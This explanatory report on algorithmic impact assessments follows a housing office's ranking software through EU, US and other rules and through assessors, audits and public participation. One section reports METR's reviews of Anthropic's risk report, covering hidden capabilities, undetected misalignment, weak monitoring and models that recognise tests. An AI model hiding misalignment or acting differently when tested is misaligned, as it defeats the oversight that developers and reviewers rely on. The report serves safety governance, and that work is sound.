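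| Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | European Commission: fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. A provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is meant to provide it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show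 that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a safety framework, set risk tiers and decide in advance what makes a risk acceptable. It must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Before release, it normally sends the AI Office a model report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The deadline for a first report on an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for other kinds of serious harm. The public sees less than the regulator, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

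The Code has already changed which risks OpenAI covers. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Code and California's law. That framework has risk tiers for all four of the Code's risks, including harmful manipulation.

SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law forbids false or misleading statements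 about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

But SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but to weaken the framework it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

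New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that rule and brought the text close to California's, but with faster incident reporting and a new office in the state's financial regulator. Congress could still override both state laws. A leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

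Of the three, only the EU Act clearly lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power is new, and it is useful only if the AI Office can tell from the documents or its own tests that a model is dangerous.

The state laws may also miss some models. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Those models may fall outside California's definition. They could still be above the EU's lower threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it. From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year, and it now has a good reason to suggest one that doesn't depend only on computing power.

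### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has carried out the best public test of a risk report so far, a review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report covers misalignment, automated research and weapons. It rates the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, and supports this rating with a chain of claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

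METR published its review of the misalignment part on 20 October 2026. Its reviewers had seen material that Anthropic left out of the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. Some of the withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public report would conclude.

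METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more worrying, because a method that would give a rating of "low" even if the risk were higher provides little evidence that the risk is low.

These findings are consistent with METR's agreement with the rating, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe even if nobody understands its goals. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic says in its policy that it expects the argument to rely on limited capabilities only at first. To reach the same rating in a year or two, the company will need much better evidence about its models' goals or about its ability to stop the models.

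A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data for this review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for models as of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, almost four months after that July date, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

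Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted parts. In a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may be right, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

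### Ratings in words and estimates in numbers

Anthropic and METR rate risk mostly in words, while other dangerous industries use numbers. Aircraft designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause. They can estimate this because they have records of how often parts fail and a good understanding of how the failures combine. Nobody has such records for a model that came out last month, so a risk estimate such as 0.2% would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

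Readers can also interpret risk estimates differently when they are expressed in words. In the August report, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did. Suppose one reader takes this to mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail, which gives a 0.6% chance of both. Another reader, thinking of 10% and 45%, gets 4.5%, more than seven times as much. The two could agree with every sentence in the report and still disagree about whether to release the model.

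Stating probabilities would also make it easier to see how the parts of an argument depend on each other. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. If these are independent, they could together justify strong confidence even if each justifies only mild confidence. But several could fail together if the models can recognise when they are being tested, which the company lists among the limitations of its analysis. Assigning a probability to the claim would require estimating how likely that is.

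*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable, then use this to help set their capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This would at least make a company explain how it chose its capability thresholds. The EU's Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but lets them do so in words or numbers.

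For now, the most useful estimates are probably rough ranges, published with the reasoning behind them. Companies can also practise forecasting events that happen often enough to check. Before a release, Anthropic's staff could write down the chance that an outsider will get past the weapons filters within six months, or that monitoring will miss a planted act of sabotage. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know whether events the staff call "unlikely" happen one time in ten or one time in three.

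## Who carries out the assessment, who checks it and who can read it

Anthropic wrote its own risk report and could redact parts of METR's review of it. The housing office has a smaller version of this problem. Its staff know more about the waiting list than any outsider, but they also chose the software and would be embarrassed if it turned out badly. The office therefore has to decide separately who writes the assessment, who checks it and who may read it, because the same people are rarely right for all three.

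### Who can demand changes

An assessment may change very little if nobody outside the organisation can act on it. *Assembling Accountability*, Data & Society's study of impact assessments in five fields, explains this using the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under this definition, an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", which can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences.

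In one of the study's examples, from 2014, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming and hired a consultancy to assess the effects. The consultants recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for threatened species and historic remains, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The federal Bureau of Land Management then took public comments and issued a permit, though it could have refused or asked for changes.

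Facebook's assessment in Myanmar had a similar start, with consultants who interviewed roughly 60 people and a published report. In both cases the company under study paid the assessor. But Anadarko needed someone else's permission, while no outside body could order Facebook to act on the findings, so Facebook decided for itself which ones to address.

Data & Society calls Facebook's situation a collapse of actor and forum, meaning that the company being held to account is also the body judging it. For the same reason, it considers voluntary audits useful but says they don't amount to accountability. Even a separate forum can be "toothless" if it can comment but can't require changes.

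At the housing office, the director who wants the software also accepts its risks, so the actor and the forum are the same person. The city council could be the forum if the office needed its approval to sign the contract. Courts can also be the forum. In the United States, decades of lawsuits have helped settle what an adequate environmental assessment must contain, but suing is slow and expensive for a household waiting for a flat.

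### Five possible assessors

The people who build or run a system know the most about it. Here they are the vendor's engineers, who decided to fill blank income boxes with the city average, and the head of allocations and the clerks at the office. They can often fix a fault in the week they find it. But their employer pays them to get the system working on time, and they easily overlook what they are used to. An engineer who has seen the city average in the code for three years probably considers it part of the design. Even willing teams struggle to find the time, as happened at the audio-streaming company.

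An internal review office, such as a data protection or ethics team, sees many systems and may recognise a fault it has met before. Its staff are not paid to launch the product. But they depend on what the product team tells them, and the same chief executive sets both budgets, so an office that blocks a popular project may have its budget cut the next year. The office works better if it can take a disagreement to the board. Data & Society accepts that an ombudsman could separate those being held to account from those judging them inside one institution, but argues that robust accountability still requires an outside forum.

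A hired consultant brings methods and experience from other clients, but usually has a few weeks to learn about the current one. The client often chooses which questions the consultant answers and which documents the consultant reads. The client also pays for the report, and the consultant can guess which findings it would welcome. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to write that a harm "may" occur when the evidence shows that it will.

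This conflict is smaller if the forum hires the consultant. In 2016, Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large development. The city's planners, rather than the developer, commissioned a consultancy to estimate what the new residents would cost in policing, schools and roads, and what they would bring in through taxes. The consultancy was therefore working for the city, which would have to pay if the estimate was wrong. Data & Society also suggests pooling money for assessments, so that no assessor depends on one company's goodwill.

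Accredited independent bodies must meet published standards and can lose their accreditation, so they have more to protect than their relationship with the client. They know how to test against set criteria, but those criteria may leave out the harm that matters. An auditor who compares scores by sex and ethnicity, as New York City requires for some hiring software, would not discover what happens to people who sleep at a relative's flat. Here too, the company being examined usually pays the fee.

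A regulator is more useful as the forum that judges an assessment than as its author. If it wrote the assessment itself, nobody would be left to judge it, and the office using the software would learn very little about its own system. A regulator also has few staff and knows little about any one office. But it earns no fee from a favourable result, can have legal power to demand documents, and can compare reports from forty cities that use the same software. Some regulators, however, become too friendly with the industry they supervise.

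For the housing software, it would make sense for the head of allocations and the clerks to write the assessment, and for the city's data protection officer to challenge it. An outside tester chosen by the council could then check the riskiest parts before the council decides.

### When a vendor withholds information

All these assessors depend on the vendor for information. The EU relies mainly on the instructions for use, and some US states also specify what developers must hand over. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), Colorado's new law requires developers to give deployers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and procedures for human review. Connecticut's law requires developers to supply enough information for deployers to meet their own duties.

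A vendor could satisfy a list like Colorado's and still leave out what the housing office most needs to know. The office should ask exactly what the software predicts, how it handles a box left blank, how its errors differ between groups of applicants, and how much notice the vendor gives before an update.

If the vendor refuses to answer, the office can offer to have one named expert read the material under a confidentiality agreement. It can also test the software without access to the code, as it did with 200 old applications. Entering a few invented households with blank incomes would probably have exposed the city average before launch. But such tests are much less useful for explaining why a score is wrong. Data & Society warns that assessors without access to the design have to rely on estimates and hypothetical models.

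Sometimes the vendor doesn't know the answer either, because it built its product on another company's model. The applicant faces the same risk whether the vendor is hiding the answer or never had it. In both cases, the office should not buy the product if a plausible bad answer would change its decision.

A city can get answers from a vendor more easily before it signs the contract, because a vendor that already has the contract can put off answering. One city may be too small a customer to insist, but a vendor would find it harder to ignore forty cities that use the same list of questions.

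### Four kinds of check

The easiest check to arrange is a senior manager's signature. It makes a named person responsible, and the manager can stop a project by refusing to sign if the assessment describes the risks honestly. However, the manager is unlikely to spot a risk that the staff left out, and may have a reason to approve the project, such as a promise to the mayor that the software would be running by spring.

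In a peer review, experts from outside the team read the assessment and question its reasoning. Canada requires this from Level II upwards. A good reviewer will ask why the office tested accuracy by nationality but not by living arrangements. Reviewers depend mostly on the documents they receive.

The third check is notification, or sending the assessment to an authority. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, describe the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template to the national market surveillance authority. Filing doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the form, but it creates a dated record that the authority can use after a complaint to show what the office that filed it knew.

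Russo Botero and Scott want authorities to examine documents before harm occurs, instead of waiting for a complaint. Reading a random sample would be an affordable way to start. If an authority received 5,000 assessments a year and a proper reading took a day, it would need about 23 full-time staff to read them all. Reading one in twenty would take little more than one person, and every deployer would know that its assessment might be read.

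Independent verification is the most thorough option because the verifier tests the claims against the system or the organisation's actual practice. It also costs the most and requires people with the right skills. California has just passed a law about who can do this work.

### What California's SB 813 creates

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for granting the status and the procedures for revoking it. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

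When the agency sets the criteria, it has to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may take money from a company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule is useful, but IVOs still have a larger incentive to please the companies they assess, because a company that gets a bad report can hire a different assessor the next year.

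The law does not require anyone to use an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company has one legal reason to volunteer, which is that if somebody sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

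According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the original bill would have given civil immunity for harms from AI that a designated private body had certified. This would have made the most lenient certifier the most attractive one. A later draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

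The public may not learn much from an IVO. Its annual report to the agency and the legislature must summarise its methods and describe changes in its governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any particular system. It may also redact trade secrets and security information, but it must then describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

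Newsom signed a companion law on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody outside the register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid financial and other interests that would impair their independence. They may not retaliate against whistleblowers, or seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. That would have been better, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same conflict of interest as one who already has an offer.

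Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements, in both cases as far as practicable. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

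Newsom's office described the laws as the first of their kind in the country, although Virginia's governor had approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April. California may soon go further, as Mills reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which should include requirements for outside evaluators and independent verification of developers' safety frameworks. Until such requirements become law, a buyer who wants an independent check has to ask for it in the contract.

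### How affected people can take part

None of the assessors described so far is personally affected by the system they assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes a process that involves affected people before a decision that matters to the company. The institute designed it for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of medical scans from England's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers who wanted to use the scans to build products would have to complete an assessment before getting access.

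The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out the steps of an assessment in order. The applicant team begins with a "reflexive exercise", in which it thinks through the possible effects of its project. A participatory workshop follows, and then a decision on whether to grant access to the data. The institute drew up terms of reference for a committee to make that decision. The assessment is then published, and the team continues to revisit it.

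Companies need scans from the NHS, so a team that ignores what it hears in the workshop risks being refused them. This makes the process a good model for other public bodies, though the institute notes that different settings would need a different accountability mechanism. The housing office, for example, can withhold a contract. According to NHS AI Lab (2022), a trial began in spring 2022. Computer Weekly quotes its aim as showing the value of helping developers to engage with patients and health workers much earlier. The stated aim doesn't show that the trial succeeded, and a well-designed process can still fail to change the products.

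In their report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott set a demanding standard for participation in a FRIA. They want the assessment to be more than a closed questionnaire, with affected groups discussing the system with experts on the subject and on fundamental rights. The organisation should address people's concerns and explain its decisions. They also want it to be possible to stop the project if it crosses a red line or if the organisation can't justify the effect on people's rights.

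Involving the people affected costs money. Suppose the housing office pays 12 applicants €25 an hour to attend two three-hour evening sessions, which comes to €1,800. Interpreters, childcare and a facilitator might bring the total to €6,000, or 67 cents for each household on the list. Staff time and a delay of several weeks would add to this. The sum is modest for software that decides who gets 500 flats a year, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that sorts the office's email. Russo Botero and Scott add that catching a problem early can save the cost of a later scandal. Data & Society warns against saving money by having people do the organisation's work unpaid.

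Choosing the 12 people is harder than paying them. A tenants' association is easy to invite, but its members already have flats. People with two jobs can't come in the evening, and the woman who left a violent partner may have good reasons not to discuss her living arrangements in front of strangers. Those who do come can't claim to speak for 9,000 households, and they may disagree with each other because moving one group up the list moves another down.

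These are good reasons not to treat a workshop as a vote. The participants can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and someone the city can hold responsible still has to choose between groups. But the office also needs information, and the group doesn't have to be representative to provide it. One person who is paid in cash can explain why people leave the income box blank. The office can recruit from different parts of the waiting list, ask a women's shelter to pass on what its residents say, and interview people one at a time. It should publish disagreements instead of averaging them.

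Another objection wrongly assumes that applicants need to understand machine learning. The office can explain in two sentences that the software predicts shelter stays, and somebody sleeping on a sister's sofa will see at once that it could miss people who have no home but don't go to a shelter.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) that some form of participation is better than none, but admits that it is unclear who should take part, who should pay and how the findings should influence the design. The first claim is too generous. If an office holds its workshop after signing the contract, the participants lose two evenings and the office can write that it "consulted the community". A short meeting before the decision, with a written reply to every concern, is much more useful.

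### Who can read the assessment

The office could publish everything, publish a summary, file the assessment with a regulator, or keep it to itself.

| Who can read it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in full | Applicants, journalists and experts can check the reasoning | It may be long and technical, and could reveal weaknesses that somebody can exploit |
| Everyone, in summary | A household can understand the main risks in minutes | The office chooses what to leave out |
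| A regulator only | Officials can see confidential details and compare cases | Applicants can't correct mistakes |
| Nobody outside | Staff may write more frankly | Outsiders may not even know the system exists |

Public access to assessments varies widely between fields. Data & Society reports that US environmental assessments must be public and open to comment. Privacy assessments by US federal agencies are also public, but often so technical that few people can follow them. Companies decide whether to release their data protection or human rights assessments, so they can withhold the ones that make them look bad.

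Vendors usually argue for secrecy on the grounds that a competitor could copy their product. That is a fair reason to withhold code, and perhaps a model's exact weights, but a poor reason to withhold what the software predicts, how it handles missing answers (for example, by filling in blank incomes with an average) or how often it is wrong about each group. Applicants need those facts to contest a decision, and a competitor could do very little with them. A city should hesitate to buy from a vendor whose advantage depends on keeping them secret.

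Security is a better reason for withholding an assessment. If the office published its assessment before restricting who can look up addresses, a violent former partner might use it to find a clerk to bribe for an address. Applicants could also exploit a full description of the scoring, for instance by falsely claiming to have stayed in a shelter. But if the scoring is kept secret, a few well-connected applicants will probably learn it anyway and have an advantage over the rest.

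A redaction rule like the one in SB 813 would deal with most of these cases. The office could black out a passage, describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for the regulator. Readers would at least know that something was missing. The trade secret exception needs a limit, though, or vendors will use it to hide embarrassing test results.

People who don't know that an algorithm has scored them cannot point out errors in the score. Since 2009 the Catalan prison service has used a system called RisCanvi, in which staff combine their own judgement with an algorithm's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. The results inform decisions on parole, temporary release and transfers. Russo Botero and Scott report that the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment process or its consequences, and that journalists had to uncover details of the system.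 The justice department commissioned an outside audit only in 2023. Other outside researchers found that the algorithm tended to overstate the risk of reoffending and produced many false alarms, but their samples were limited, so the size of the error is uncertain.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that publishing an assessment is not enough, because people must also be able to understand, challenge or discuss the findings. It notes that Canada publishes its assessments without making clear whether anyone can contest them. A housing office, for example, should publish the name of someone who has to respond to questions and challenges.

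### A one-page card for lay readers

Few applicants will read 64 pages, even if they can. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tried to fit the essentials on a single card, somewhat like a nutrition label. They collected 14 design patterns from earlier work, then ran three focus groups with 12 people (AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary individuals). Each participant sketched a card, and the researchers based their own design on the sketches and eight requirements from the discussions.

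The top of the card gives the system's name, its purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act. The middle lists benefits, then pairs each type of risk with measures against it and marks who remains exposed. It also shows what data the system uses and how accurate its models are. The bottom gives ways to report a problem, a registered address and any certificates. A QR code links to the full assessment. One sample card covers an assistant for allocating housing benefit.

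The researchers tested the card online with 235 people: developers, compliance experts, and members of the public chosen to reflect the US population by age, sex and race. Each person used a card for one system and a full report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' bodies and a licence-plate detector. Participants used each document to write an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask for the system's removal, and gave their reasons.

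All three groups finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. They also strongly preferred it, the public most of all. Having people write an email is a more useful test than asking whether they like a document, because an affected person might really write to the organisation. The results also suggest that experts don't need the long version for every task.

The test didn't show whether readers would notice a harm that the card left out. The card was meant to use phrases of no more than 8 to 11 words. "People who stay with relatives may rank too low" and "A caseworker ranks them by hand instead" both fit that limit. The reason these people may rank too low is that the software predicts shelter stays, but that explanation has to go somewhere else, and a reader who never learns it can't ask whether other groups have the same problem.

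The wording of the first version suited readers aged 16 to 17, so it may be too difficult for applicants who read in a second language. The test also had no tasks involving someone whose own home depended on the system. The housing office could easily check whether its card works by giving it to ten people at the counter and asking what they would do if they thought their rank was wrong.

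## What the law requires in the European Union, Canada and other countries

The housing office could do everything described so far by choice. Whether it has to depends on the country, on what kind of body the office is, and sometimes on when it first used the software. This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Who must assess, and when | Start | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
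|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Binding, not yet in force | Public bodies and some private deployers, before first using certain high-risk systems | December 2027 | A national authority; the public gets a summary from public authorities | Mostly left to member states |
| EU: data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Binding | Whoever decides how to use personal data, before high-risk processing | May 2018 | Usually nobody outside | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
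| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on federal departments | Departments, before a system helps make decisions about people | April 2020 | Everyone | Internal government sanctions |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Requires risk management, only urges impact assessment | Companies offering "high-impact" AI | January 2026 | Nobody automatically | None for skipping the impact assessment |
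| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Bill | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | None yet | The public would see the conclusions | R$50 million or 2% of Brazilian revenue |
| China: personal information law | Binding | Anyone using personal data for automated decisions, beforehand | November 2021 | Kept on file for three years | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| China: algorithm filing | Binding | Online services that could sway or mobilise the public | March 2022 | The internet regulator; the public sees part | 100,000 yuan |
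| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Governments, which must see that assessments happen | After five ratifications | Each state decides | No fines |
| United Kingdom: data protection law | Binding, but not specific to AI | Much the same as the EU's DPIA | May 2018 | Usually nobody outside | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

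Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The Act's text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

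The other high-risk category covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product safety law already requires an outside body to check that product. Many medical devices need such a check. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this category. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that sends a lift to the floor where people are probably waiting would not be high-risk, but one that stops the doors from closing on a hand would be. AI in machinery now comes mainly under the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements.

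A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The Act allows this for a system that does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. In the housing office, examples might be tools that sort forms by language, correct the grammar in a clerk's letter, flag a clerk whose rankings have become inconsistent, or translate documents for the file.

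But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health or likely behaviour. The housing software predicts whether each household will enter a shelter, so the vendor could not use the exemption even if it described the ranking as "preparatory".

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It has to write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The July amendments removed the short summary of those reasons from the registration form. Authorities can still demand the full written reasons, but a journalist or an applicant will see only which of the four conditions the provider relied on. The change saves the provider very little work and makes a false claim much harder for outsiders to notice.

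### Which deployers need a FRIA

Most private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to do a FRIA. Article 27 applies only to systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. It binds only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

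| System, if new in 2028 | High-risk? | FRIA? | DPIA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private employer's CV screener | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bank's credit model for individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public hospital's emergency triage tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Housing office's ranking software | Almost certainly | Yes, if high-risk | Yes |

The employer is exempt from the FRIA because it is not a public body and doesn't provide a public service. A city using the same screener to hire clerks would need a FRIA, even though the people it rejected would lose the same thing. As a deployer, the private employer must still follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and inform its workers' representatives and the applicants.

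The usual distinction between public and private bodies does not apply to credit scoring. The requirement depends on how the model is used, so a furniture shop that scores customers before offering them instalments would need a FRIA, just as a bank would. The rule does not cover models that score only companies, because Annex III refers to natural persons. It also excludes models that only detect financial fraud, even though a false alarm could leave a customer without a working bank card for days.

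Hospitals are the hardest case, because their software can be both listed in Annex III and a medical device. Annex III names emergency patient triage, so a tool that decides who sees a doctor first requires a FRIA. A program that reads scans and moves suspected tumours to the top of the radiologist's queue may be high-risk only as a medical device. In that case Article 27 does not apply, although a patient whose tumour the program misses could be harmed just as badly. A private clinic that treats patients for the public health service would probably count as providing a public service. This is more doubtful for a clinic that takes only paying customers.

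The housing office is clearly a public body, so whether it needs a FRIA depends on whether its software is on the list in Annex III. The list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance and services, or to grant or withdraw them. The software's ranking largely determines who receives a flat, and the Act's introductory text mentions housing assistance, so the vendor would have a weak argument if it objected that the software only ranks 9,000 households that are already eligible. The introductory text also names housing as a public service that private bodies can provide, so a private housing association would probably need a FRIA too.

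### Who receives it, and what happens if it is missing

The deployer must send its completed template to the national market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database, where most entries are public. Applicants in the imaginary city could therefore read a summary of the housing office's FRIA, but a bank's customers would have no such right.

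Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer if necessary. In July, the European Parliament and Council specified that this must happen without undue delay. An equality body investigating complaints from cash workers could use this power to find out whether the office had ever considered blank income boxes.

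The Act's penalties are less clear than most summaries suggest. A vendor that breaches its risk management duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. The list of offences that carry this fine includes breaches of a deployer's general duties but omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Each member state has to set its own penalty for a missing FRIA and can decide whether and how much to fine public authorities, so a city might face a large fine in one country and only a warning in another.

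An exception applies to systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, the July amendments allow the higher fine for breaking any applicable provision, whether or not it is listed. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider, so this will affect hardly any of the organisations that need a FRIA.

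### The new dates and systems already in use

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of product safety law. An emergency triage tool that falls into both groups appears to come under the earlier date, since it is on the Annex III list.

According to the amending regulation, late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities both contributed to the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and the rest were still in development. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to use them.

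The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Private banks have no final deadline, so a credit model that is in use by November 2027 and keeps the same design might never need a FRIA.

If the housing office starts its two-year contract in January 2027, the contract would end in January 2029, nineteen months before the 2030 deadline, and the office would never have to do a FRIA. If it waited until January 2028 and bought a newly released product, it would need a FRIA before the first ranking. The deadline depends on when the vendor first put that type and model on the EU market, so a second city could buy the original software, unchanged, in 2028 and apparently also have until 2030.

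This gives vendors a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid changing them. It also makes it very important which design changes count as "significant". Switching the housing software from predicting shelter stays to a different measure of need would surely count. Retraining the same model on another year of applications might not, even if it moved hundreds of households up or down the list.

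### The assessment that is already due

Regardless of these dates, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the housing office, and not usually its vendor.

The article always requires a DPIA in three situations: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases. The housing office, the bank and the employer would normally fall under the first situation and the hospital under the second. A DPIA is still required when a person makes the final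 decision, because the first situation requires only that decisions be based on the automated evaluation.

A DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. It must review the assessment if the risk changes. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, and the data protection authority sees it only on request or if the planned measures would leave a high risk.

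Article 22 of the GDPR also generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions affect them seriously, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) notes that this article is relevant to hiring. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling matters for the housing office because nobody reads the files of most households on its list, so a court might well decide that the software alone made the decision to keep them waiting.

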